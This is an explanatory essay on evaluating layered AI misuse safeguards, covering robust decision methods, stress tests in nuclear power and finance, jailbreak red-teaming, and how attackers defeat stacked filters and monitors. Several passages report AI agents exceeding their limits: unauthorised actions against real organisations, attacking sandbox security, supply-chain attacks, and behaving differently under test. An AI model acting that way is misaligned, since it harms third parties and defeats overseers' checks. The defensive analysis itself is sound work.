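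They compared five ways of choosing how much pollution to allow. One maximised expected utility and another followed the precautionary principle. The other three were versions of robust decision making. Of these, the first looked for a strategy that gave up a little performance to depend less on assumptions, the second for one that was good enough in many different futures, and the third for one that left the village free to change course later.

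ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise, reconstructs the model. The lake retains 20% of its phosphorus, the pollutant, from one year to the next. Natural sources add about 0.1 units a year, and the village adds more. Once the concentration passes the threshold, phosphorus recycled within the lake adds another 0.25 a year. The village gains 1 for each unit of pollution but loses 10 a year if the lake is murky. It revises its estimate of the threshold as it observes the lake.

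Suppose evidence from nearby lakes puts the threshold at about 0.8. If the village trusts that evidence completely, its best strategy starts with 0.31 units of pollution a year. The lake begins at 0.125, so after one year the concentration averages

0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435.

That is safe if the threshold is 0.8 or 0.9. If the threshold is 0.3, the lake has already turned murky, and the village can't repair it even by stopping all pollution, because natural and recycled phosphorus alone would keep the concentration at about (0.1 + 0.25) / 0.8 = 0.44.

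The course exercise compares this strategy with a very cautious one that starts with 0.01 units of pollution. Caution leaves the village about 8 units of long-run value worse off if the threshold is 0.9, but about 293 units better off if it is 0.3. If those were the only two possible thresholds, caution would have the higher expected value once the probability of the lower one was above 2.6%. These figures come from the exercise, whose author could not fully reproduce the original results, so they illustrate how the model behaves but don't confirm the study.

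Lempert and Collins found that the three robust approaches led to similar strategies. They concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones if the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. The range of options matters for safeguards too. If the developer of the example stack could only add more layers of the same kind, it would need sixteen in total to get below 1% in the future with hard cases. An independent layer is available, which makes the choice easier.

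*Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, a later study of a similar lake, used a computer search to find strategies that balance several goals, then retested them under deep uncertainty. The strategy that maximised expected utility performed much worse in the retest.

Both studies compare strategies inside a model whose futures the researchers chose, and show that a strategy tuned to one estimate can do very badly if the estimate is wrong. Neither shows that villages or companies decide better when they use RDM. Lempert and his colleagues accepted in 2006 that this claim needs empirical testing, and in 2019 Lempert still listed more extensive evaluation of the method's effects as future work.

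### Comparison with info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, is another way to find options that stay acceptable when assumptions are wrong. The analyst starts with a best estimate and asks, for each option, how far reality could depart from that estimate in any direction before the option fails to meet the requirement. The option that tolerates the largest departure is the most robust.

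For the example stack, the best estimate might be h = 0% and r = 10%. Suppose both rise at the same pace towards the ends of their ranges, 20% and 100%. With a tolerance of 1%, A first fails 51% of the way and B 56%, so B is more robust. With a tolerance of 0.1%, A is more robust, first failing at 28% compared with 24% for B. In this example, info-gap analysis gives the same rankings as counting acceptable futures.

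In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (2012), Hall, Lempert and colleagues applied both methods to the same choice between greenhouse gas emissions paths. Their model included an unknown threshold for abrupt climate change and allowed policymakers to learn about that threshold over time. The two methods led to "similar but not identical" recommendations.

Hall and colleagues find that info-gap and RDM differ in the order of analysis, in how they treat gains and losses, and in how they handle imprecise information about probabilities. The order can matter because an info-gap analyst has to choose a central estimate before testing the options, while an RDM analyst can test them without one. An info-gap analyst can also study the chance of a windfall separately, whereas regret counts a missed gain in the same way as a loss.

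*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) criticizes a draft of the study, mainly for its use of a central estimate. The reviewer argues that if the uncertainty is as severe as info-gap analysts say, the estimate may be little better than a wild guess, and there is no reason to think the truth lies near it. An option that holds up near the estimate may fail almost everywhere else. The draft had only 2,662 possible futures and four strategies, so it was feasible to test every strategy in every future.

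That objection is strong when the estimate has little evidence behind it, but when the estimate is well supported, it is useful to know how wrong it can be before an option fails. The developer of the example stack has good evidence for q but almost none for h and r, so RDM suits its problem better. The reviewer didn't show that the climate results were wrong. The draft didn't specify the function that scored each strategy, so the reviewer couldn't check the results.

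The draft also said that neither method ranks options strictly and both summarise trade-offs for decision-makers. The reviewer objected that other info-gap publications, including Ben-Haim's, recommend choosing the most robust option.

### The argument for robust satisficing

A decision rule can be defended on the grounds that it works well in practice, or that it describes what makes a decision rational. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, raises the question of which defense fits RDM. Mogensen and Thorstad think the method is too young to have a suitable track record in long-term policy, where results take decades to appear. They argue that if robust satisficing is convincing, it must be because of the reasoning behind it.

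That reasoning, as they reconstruct it from the work of Lempert and his colleagues, runs roughly as follows:

1. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence is compatible with many different sets of probabilities.
2. An option that is best under one set may be poor, or even catastrophic, under others.
3. It is unwise to optimise for a single best guess when the evidence doesn't rule out those other sets.
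4. It is better to choose an option that does acceptably under as many of them as possible.

The philosopher John Broome rejects the third step. He advises policymakers to guess the probabilities as best they can and then maximise expected value. By this rule, a developer of the example stack who guesses a 1% probability for the future with hard cases should choose A, and one who guesses 2% should choose B. A supporter of robust satisficing would reply that the developer has no evidence to distinguish 1% from 2%, so the decision would rest on an arbitrary number.

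Even for someone who accepts that reply, the fourth step does not follow from the third alone, because there are other ways of deciding with many sets of probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad object that these rules make the decision depend too much on a few of the sets. One rule permits any option that is best under at least one set, so it would permit both A and B if A were best under one set and B under another. Another compares only the lowest expected value of each option, so the decision depends entirely on the most pessimistic set. A third averages only the most pessimistic and most optimistic results. At the opposite extreme, a rule that permits only options that are best under every set may permit none.

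### Hidden probabilities

With robust satisficing, the analyst avoids these problems by considering how many sets of probabilities favour an option. But there may be infinitely many, so she needs a way to measure them before she can say one option does well under "more" of them than another. If she gives them all equal weight, she seems to have assigned probabilities, which deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

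The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that uncertainty about probabilities reduces to ordinary probability. Suppose the developer gives equal weight to two views, that the future with hard cases has a probability of 0% and that it has a probability of 20%. Then it should assign that future a probability of 10%. An analyst who counts futures also assigns them probabilities implicitly. In 1972, the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged that their own measure of robustness, which counts acceptable outcomes, is equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and valuing each at 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if not.

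Mogensen and Thorstad reply that weights are probabilities only if they apply to alternatives of which exactly one is true. The philosopher James Joyce defends the view that a rational person with vague evidence should have vague opinions. On this view, no single set of probabilities is correct, so weighting the sets is more like counting votes on a committee than estimating which member is right.

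Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how convincing this reply is. Writers on RDM often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists but nobody knows it. The reply also doesn't work when analysts count futures instead of sets of probabilities, as they usually do in RDM, because exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad think the objection is harder to avoid in that case.

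The example stack shows when the problem matters. At a tolerance of 1%, B succeeds wherever A does, so the developer can choose without weighing futures against each other. At 0.1%, each option succeeds in some futures where the other fails, and the ranking depends on the sample:

| Range of h | Futures in which A meets 0.1% | Futures in which B meets 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 20% | 27% | 22% |
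| 0% to 0.5% | 79% | 84% |

An analyst who reported only the first row would recommend A because of the range she happened to choose. She can avoid this by reporting how likely a future must be before it changes the decision, as with the 1.6% threshold for regret.

### Why settle for good enough?

Someone who wants a robust choice doesn't have to satisfice. Under a rule Martin Starr proposed in 1966, the decision-maker considers every possible set of probabilities and chooses the option that is best under the largest number of them.

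The best-known defence of satisficing comes from Herbert Simon, who studied how people with limited time and information make decisions. He argued that someone who examines options one after another can save effort by stopping at the first one that is good enough. RDM involves some searching, since analysts can add new options. But as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, it uses satisficing to compare options that have already been identified, so Simon's reason doesn't apply to that comparison.

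Mogensen and Thorstad defend satisficing against the objection that it seems irrational because it could let a developer choose a stack that is worse than another in every future, as long as both meet the tolerance often enough. They reply that meeting the tolerance can be necessary rather than sufficient. The developer would first find the stacks that meet it in enough futures, then use other grounds to choose among them and discard any that are worse in every respect.

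They also offer a more positive reason, borrowed from voting theory. If each set of probabilities is a voter, Starr's rule is like an election in which each voter chooses only one candidate, while robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which voters can choose every candidate they find acceptable.

When each voter has only one vote, similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose a rule layer is the best addition to a stack under 60% of the sets of probabilities, and a fourth similar layer is best under the other 40%. Starr's rule picks the rule layer. Now suppose two suppliers offer slightly different rule layers, and each is best under 30% of the sets. The fourth similar layer wins with 40%, even though a rule layer is still best under 60%. Under approval voting, if one rule layer is acceptable under a set, the other probably is too, so the fourth similar layer doesn't win just because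 there are two rule layers.

This matters for safeguards because the list of options is partly arbitrary. A developer could list one rule layer or twenty versions of it, and the number of versions shouldn't determine whether the developer adopts rules at all.

Satisficing has this advantage only if the standard for an acceptable option is fixed. RDM analysts often accept an option if its regret is small, and regret depends on the other options available. Suppose the developer accepts regret of up to 1 point. In the original pair of futures, B passes in both and A passes only when there are no hard cases. Then someone proposes C, a stack designed for disguised requests. It lets through 2% of cases if none are hard and 0.2% if some are. B's regret in the future with hard cases rises from zero to 1.3 points, so B now passes in only one future, as do A and C. B no longer passes in more futures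 than A, although neither stack has changed. Under a fixed limit on the joint miss rate, adding C could not change how A and B compare.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes favour regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding the effects of an arbitrary list matters more. They add that a catastrophe is bad whether or not anyone could have prevented it, so a fixed limit also suits decisions about catastrophic risk better. A developer who accepts this would use the 1% tolerance to decide which stacks are safe enough, and could still use regret to choose among them.

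They acknowledge a gap in their defence. Approval voting may be better than giving each voter one vote, but some of the many other voting methods may be better still without needing a threshold. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying satisficing. It is less serious for a developer with a legal or contractual limit on harm, because the threshold already exists and the question is how reliably a stack will meet it.

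### Use in AI policy

Two papers from 2026 bring RDM into AI policy, but neither applies the full method to a stack of AI safeguards, and perhaps no published study does.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends RDM as an alternative to relying on disputed forecasts, but describes it in one paragraph and doesn't test any plan across many futures. Mengesha argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in specified scenarios. Such a registry could reveal gaps and incompatible plans.

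In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply what they call the principles of RDM to what governments should be able to do in an AI crisis, such as shut down a deployed model. Their scenarios cover loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. Within each class, they chose the most varied scenarios rather than the most likely ones.

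The research team then judged whether each government capability would be useful in each scenario, whether a government could use it in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They compared the capabilities under five decision rules. One counted the scenarios in which a capability helps without causing serious side effects, and another considered only the worst scenarios. Most rules produced nearly the same order, with the ability to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries near the top. The exception, a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, ranked containing a deployed model first.

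If that agreement held up, governments could start preparing before deciding how much risk to accept. But the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and say they consider the specific ranking tentative.

Like RDM, the study considers many futures without weighting them by likelihood, and it scores options by the share of futures in which they are good enough. But it has no model to calculate outcomes, so the ratings are the team's judgements. It also doesn't search systematically for the conditions in which an option fails, or revise the options and test them again. Its options are government capabilities, not the filters, monitors and reviewers that protect an AI system.

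Mengesha and colleagues also face the problem of hidden probabilities. They acknowledge that if scenarios have no explicit weights, the choice of scenarios becomes an implicit weighting. As a warning, they cite 15 scenarios the US government used for national planning. Twelve involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat.

A developer could apply the full cycle to its safeguards with a model as simple as the one used here for A and B. It would need records of how the layers perform on the same cases, which Yang and Alotaibi and Ahmed have shown how to collect. It would also need ranges for h and r wide enough for its critics to accept. Finally, it would have to include futures in which attackers respond to the stack it chooses, because B keeps its advantage only while the rules keep working.

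## Adversarial stress tests

A developer can include attackers in a model, but those attackers will do only what the modeller thought of. Testers can learn more by stress testing the actual stack, which means searching for conditions under which it fails. They choose conditions for their severity, even if those conditions seem very unlikely.

### Four kinds of stress test

In the simplest stress test, testers choose one severe scenario in advance and work out how well the layered safeguards would work. In a reverse stress test, they start from a failure they want to avoid and work backwards to the conditions that would cause it, as engineers do with a fault tree. They can also switch off a layer and measure how much the others still stop. Finally, they can test all the layers together against an adaptive adversary, who changes the attack in response to the safeguards.

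The example stack, with 5% hard cases that each layer misses 90% of the time, normally lets through 3.7% of harmful cases. The four tests give very different results:

| Test | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed severe scenario | Hard cases rise to 20% of harmful cases | 14.7% get through |
| Reverse test | 10% of harmful cases get through | Requires 13.6% of cases to be hard |
| Removing a layer | Two layers remain | 5.0% get through |
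| Adaptive adversary | The attacker sends only hard cases | 72.9% get through |

Removing a layer is also a simple way to check whether failures are linked. Here it raises the joint miss rate by only a third, from 3.7% to 5.0%. If the layers failed independently and each missed 14%, removing one would raise the joint miss rate sevenfold. The developer doesn't need to know which cases are hard or how common they are to make this comparison. The result is harder to interpret if the remaining layers depend on the removed one, as with the reviewer who sees only what a classifier flags.

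### When the attacker chooses the cases

The 3.7% figure averages ordinary and hard cases in their usual proportions. An attacker who can recognise hard cases will send only those. Each layer misses 90% of hard cases, so the chance that one gets past all three is 0.9³, or about 73%.

This attacker's success rate doesn't depend on h, the share of hard cases. If the developer made hard cases ten times rarer, the joint miss rate on normal traffic would fall from 3.7% to about 0.5%, but she would still succeed 73% of the time. Improving the layers on ordinary cases wouldn't lower her success rate either.

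Hard cases are more difficult to find when they are rarer. An attacker who tries cases at random needs about 27 tries on average to get one through when 5% of cases are hard, and about 215 when 0.5% are. But when 5% are hard, 97% of the cases that get through are hard ones, so she can probably tell from her first success what kind of case to send next.

The attacker also changes how the two extra layers compare. With option A, the fourth similar layer, she succeeds 66% of the time. With option B, the fixed rules, she succeeds 29% of the time until she learns to avoid the rules, and 73% of the time after that.

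### Nuclear plants after Fukushima

Two weeks after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, European leaders called for stress tests of all the EU's nuclear plants. FANC's *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011), from Belgium's nuclear regulator, show how the tests worked. Operators had to assume that one line of defence after another failed, "irrespective of the probability of this loss".

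Operators had to assume that the plant lost electricity from the grid first, then from the ordinary backup generators, then from any other backup. They also had to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site for 72 hours, and no light portable equipment for 24. If an event could plausibly affect several reactors on a site, they had to assume it affected all of them at once. They then had to state how long the plant could withstand these conditions and look for "cliff-edge effects", points at which the situation suddenly gets much worse, such as when the batteries run out or water comes over a dike.

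This approach avoids the problem of measuring linked failures. If the test assumes that the grid and the generators have failed together, an operator doesn't need to know how likely that is.

Operators assessed their own plants, and national regulators checked the results. More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries then examined the national reports and asked over 2,000 questions. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012) gives these typical times if a plant loses all its alternating-current power and nobody takes countermeasures:

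| Situation | Time until the fuel overheats or is uncovered |
|---|---|
| Some boiling water reactors | 30 to 40 minutes |
| Large pressurised water reactor at full power | 1 to 4 hours |
| Pressurised water reactor opened for refuelling a few days after shutdown | 1 to 3 hours |
| Small pressurised water reactor | About 10 hours |
| Advanced gas-cooled reactor | More than 10 hours |
| Storage pool holding a reactor's entire fuel load | 7 to 9 hours |

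Many of these estimates are deliberately cautious, and most plants had ways to gain time. Diesel-driven pumps, for example, could extend the time before fuel damage to more than 72 hours. Such figures are useful because they don't depend on an estimate of how likely a power loss is. An operator can compare them with the time workers need to connect a mobile generator.

The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) reports that nearly all plants needed improvements, although national regulators concluded that none had to close for technical reasons. The tests identified hundreds of technical upgrades, which the Commission estimated would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor. In four reactors, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power, the main means of removing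 heat, or both. Some countries had not fully carried out measures agreed after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Many operators added mobile generators and pumps. Over a third of the plants had adopted a "hardened core", a separate set of safety equipment built to survive earthquakes and floods well beyond those the plant was designed for. This equipment makes the layered safeguards less dependent on supports that one disaster could destroy, as long as the same disaster doesn't also destroy its storage building. The Board recommended that regulators check this.

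For the tests, operators were supposed to raise the assumed flood level step by step until something failed, but only a few countries did this. Many others argued that floods high enough to cause a failure were extremely rare, though the tests were meant to set aside that kind of reasoning. The Board recommended that they do the exercise unless they had overwhelming evidence that such floods almost never happen.

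Greenpeace's *Critical Review of EU Stress Tests* (2012) argues that analysts should exclude an accident scenario only if it is physically impossible, because Fukushima showed that highly unlikely events do happen. That standard would have prevented the evasion over floods. But because it ignores probabilities, it doesn't help regulators decide which of hundreds of weaknesses to fix first, and the Commission acknowledged that they still needed criteria for this.

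The European tests also had no intelligent opponent. According to World Nuclear News' *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'*, they focused on natural events and on managing the loss of safety functions. A separate EU group considered security but did not examine individual plants. Belgium, however, included terrorist attacks in its tests. Assuming that a system has failed covers some sabotage, because the batteries last equally long whatever caused the failure, but it doesn't cover a saboteur who sees the new mobile generator and destroys that too.

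### A shock common to all banks

*Stress tests & Critical Infrastructure* (2014), an EU feasibility study, proposes extending stress tests from nuclear power and finance to other essential systems. Financial regulators mostly use fixed scenarios. In 2011, the EU's banking authority tested banks against published scenarios and a common capital standard, and planned to publish each bank's results (EBA, 2011). Belgium's central bank (NBB) gave insurers a common cyber scenario in which ransomware hit 10% of the businesses they insured and interrupted work for 17 to 25 days.

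Because every firm faces the same shock, the regulator can see how many would be in trouble at once. Adding up each firm's own worst case would not show this, because those cases might never happen together. But a common shock does not capture losses that spread from one firm to another. The European rule *Review of models, stress testing and back testing* therefore requires clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms, to consider close links between their members, the chance that several default, and contagion among them.

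A developer could apply the same idea by running all its safeguards through one scenario, such as a week in which a fifth of harmful requests use a new disguise. This would test the safeguards against that disguise but not against later ones.

### Recent tests of AI safeguards

Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attack safeguards with developers' permission. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that they had broken the safeguards of every system tested by December 2025. But for some models, the time needed to do so rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse also took longer than getting other harmful content, about 5 hours compared with 10 minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, which suggests that the gains came from work on the safeguards.

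In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks, which work for many different requests, against the best-defended systems. An earlier test in which human attackers needed hours may therefore be a poor guide to how long an automated attack takes.

AISI also tests particular layers. In July, it described attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally. In October, it assessed filtering dangerous material out of training data as a safeguard for biological models that anyone can download. The filtering was effective and removed little else, but its effect might not survive further training by a user. Whether the safeguard passes therefore depends on what the testers allow the attacker to do.

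How testers choose attacks can also distort the result. In November, AISI published a case study, *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, in which one component of a test could undermine claims that a monitor was reliable. For the same example stack, testers who sample attacks in their usual proportions will report that 3.7% get through, while testers who select the hard ones will report 73%.

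Tests with one layer switched off show what the remaining safeguards can do without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers that normally protect it, and notes that these tests measure only one layer. One design used a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacker program that had not supplied any training data. In the other, attackers could respond to the model's answers over a long conversation. Astra did better than earlier models in both.

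For the second design, OpenAI reports the worst result for a given number of attempts. If an attacker gets 100 attempts, the model passes only if it resists all of them, which is much harder than resisting an average attempt. In one of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, Astra raised the average rate of resistance from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeded would fall from 98% to 19%. With 1,000 attempts, the chance would be 88% even with Astra.

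Treating the attempts as independent is only a rough assumption. If they all rely on the same trick, 1,000 attempts may achieve no more than one. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than calculated.

Switching off a layer can be dangerous if the test isn't properly contained. In one cyber test, AISI found that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the cyber classifiers.

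### From test results to an estimate of risk

A developer who knows that testers needed seven hours to get past a stack still has to work out whether the stack is safe enough. One way is to build a structured argument, or safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases that rely on the model lacking a dangerous ability from cases that rely on measures to control it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for an imaginary AI assistant.

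The argument concerns novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts first write a set of harmful requests representing what a novice would need. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes, and grades the answers by how useful they are compared with an unprotected model's.

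The developer tests account bans separately, because constantly banning the red team would waste the team's time. Instead, the developer tells members when they would have been banned and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, which determines the size of the penalty.

The next step is to convert time into risk:

expected harm = number of attempts × harm per success × average chance of success.

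An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying, and safeguards lower it by using up some of that time. If a task takes 30 days with an unprotected assistant and the safeguards add another 30, the attacker has to persist for 60 days to have the same chance.

In an invented example with 100 attempts a year, half the people give up after 30 days and the other half after 90. The safeguards double the time it takes to make any given amount of progress.

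| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | 3.5% | 2 |

The assistant adds 4.5 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.5 with them. The safeguards therefore remove eight ninths of the added risk, even if the red team eventually gets every request answered. Recording only whether the red team succeeded would make the safeguards look like a complete failure.

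Most of the safeguards, except bans, operate together during the main test, so the developer doesn't need to multiply their separate miss rates. Adding the average time attackers take to get past the classifiers to the average time they take to get past bans gives the right average total even if the two times are linked, but the risk comes mainly from the fastest attackers. Suppose getting past the classifiers takes half of attackers one day and the other half nine days, and the same is true of bans. The average total is ten days whether or not the times are linked, but half of attackers finish in two days if the same people are fast at both, compared with a quarter if the two speeds are unrelated.

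Clymer and colleagues also assume that each attempt is independent. A jailbreak that spreads online breaks this assumption because it helps many people at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if every safeguard suddenly stopped working. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need a long time to do serious harm. A developer that keeps testing after release and can fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would have enough time.

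The simulation would be less reassuring for harm that takes only a few requests or a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats for future work. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to estimate how many people will try to cause harm, how long they will persist and how much harm they could do, so a developer should run the model with many different values rather than rely on one result. Using the most cautious value for every input isn't a complete solution, because it could lead developers to restrict models that pose little danger.

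### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers send 1,000 randomly chosen harmful cases to a stack, and none gets through. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.3%. For other numbers of cases, the limit is approximately

3 / number of cases tested.

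It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate of the safeguard stack is below 0.1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. These figures hold only if the stack stays the same and the test cases are a random sample of those it will face in use.

An attacker violates the last condition. Suppose only one harmful case in a thousand is hard for the example stack. The joint miss rate is then 0.17%, and about 18% of tests with 1,000 random cases will produce no failures. Testers who see no failures and claim that the rate is below 0.3% will be right about normal traffic, but an attacker who finds the hard cases will succeed 73% of the time.

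Using skilled attackers instead of random cases makes the test more realistic but changes how the results should be interpreted. If ten people each make 100 attempts and all fail, the testers have about ten independent trials rather than 1,000, because each person's attempts draw on the same knowledge and ideas. They can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of similar attackers would succeed with the same time and tools. This bound doesn't apply to attackers with more time, or to attacks made after one of them publishes a successful method.

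Two sets of tests on GPT-6 Astra show that a model that behaves well in one set may still misbehave in another. OpenAI gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But AISI found in its simulations that Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on.

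Both tests can be accurate because they put the models in different situations. But a developer who had seen only the first might have expected Astra to do better than its predecessors in the second too. OpenAI says in a later addition to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also warns that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so more trials of the same kind might only repeat a misleading result.

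### Layers against an intelligent attacker

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a forum post by OscarD (2025), argues that an intelligent opponent can look for the weakest point in every layer, and that a sufficiently capable one may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. One very secure layer could then be a better investment than many weak ones.

Layered safeguards multiply an attacker's work only if she can't defeat them one at a time. A combination lock with three wheels of ten digits, for example, has 1,000 combinations. But if each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries, because she can solve each wheel separately. Developers therefore have a reason not to reveal which layer stopped a request.

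Another commenter, zeshen, replies that safety engineers add barriers to back up a good one, not to replace it with several poor ones. OscarD answers that budgets are limited, so money spent on an extra layer can't be spent on improving an existing one. Which point matters more depends on how much further the best layer can be improved.

A more radical objection is that studying correlations is pointless because an intelligent attacker can make otherwise separate failures coincide. In the earlier example, the two layers with different hard cases jointly miss only 1.8% of cases in normal traffic. An attacker who sends cases that are hard for just one layer succeeds 9% of the time. If she can make a case that is hard for both, she succeeds 81% of the time, and records of normal traffic might contain no such case.

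As the objection says, a phi measured on a fixed set of cases can't predict an attacker's success, but correlations still matter. If both layers had the same hard cases, the attacker would reach 81% without combining anything. Layers with different weaknesses at least give her an extra problem to solve, which may have no solution. Correlations also matter directly for harm that occurs without a skilled attacker, such as harm caused by a careless user or an AI agent's mistake.

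Researchers can test whether attackers can defeat several layers at once. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their assembled stacks, six weaker safeguards together did only slightly better than the best of the six alone, and adding those six to the strong guard model made little difference. This supports OscarD's preference for one strong layer, at least for the safeguards tested here, but Alotaibi and Ahmed could establish it only by measuring how the layers worked together.

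OscarD also accepts that a layer that fails to stop an attack may still delay it, make it more expensive or reveal it. There is some evidence that AI safeguards make attacks more expensive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably break each of four leading models. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak estimated to cost less than $14,000. That would deter many casual users, but probably not a government.

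How much it helps to reveal an attack depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose each failed try has some chance, d, of getting her caught and shut out. If each try succeeds with probability s, her chance of succeeding before that happens is

s / (s + (1 − s)d).

For the example stack, this gives:

| Chance that a failed try gets the attacker shut out | Attacker who tries cases at random | Attacker who knows the hard cases |
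|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 96% |
| 50% | 7% | 84% |

Detection works well against attackers who have to search for a way past the safeguards, because searching produces many failed attempts, but it does little against those who already have a method that usually works the first time. Once such a method becomes public, protection depends on whether the developer can block it before too many people use it.
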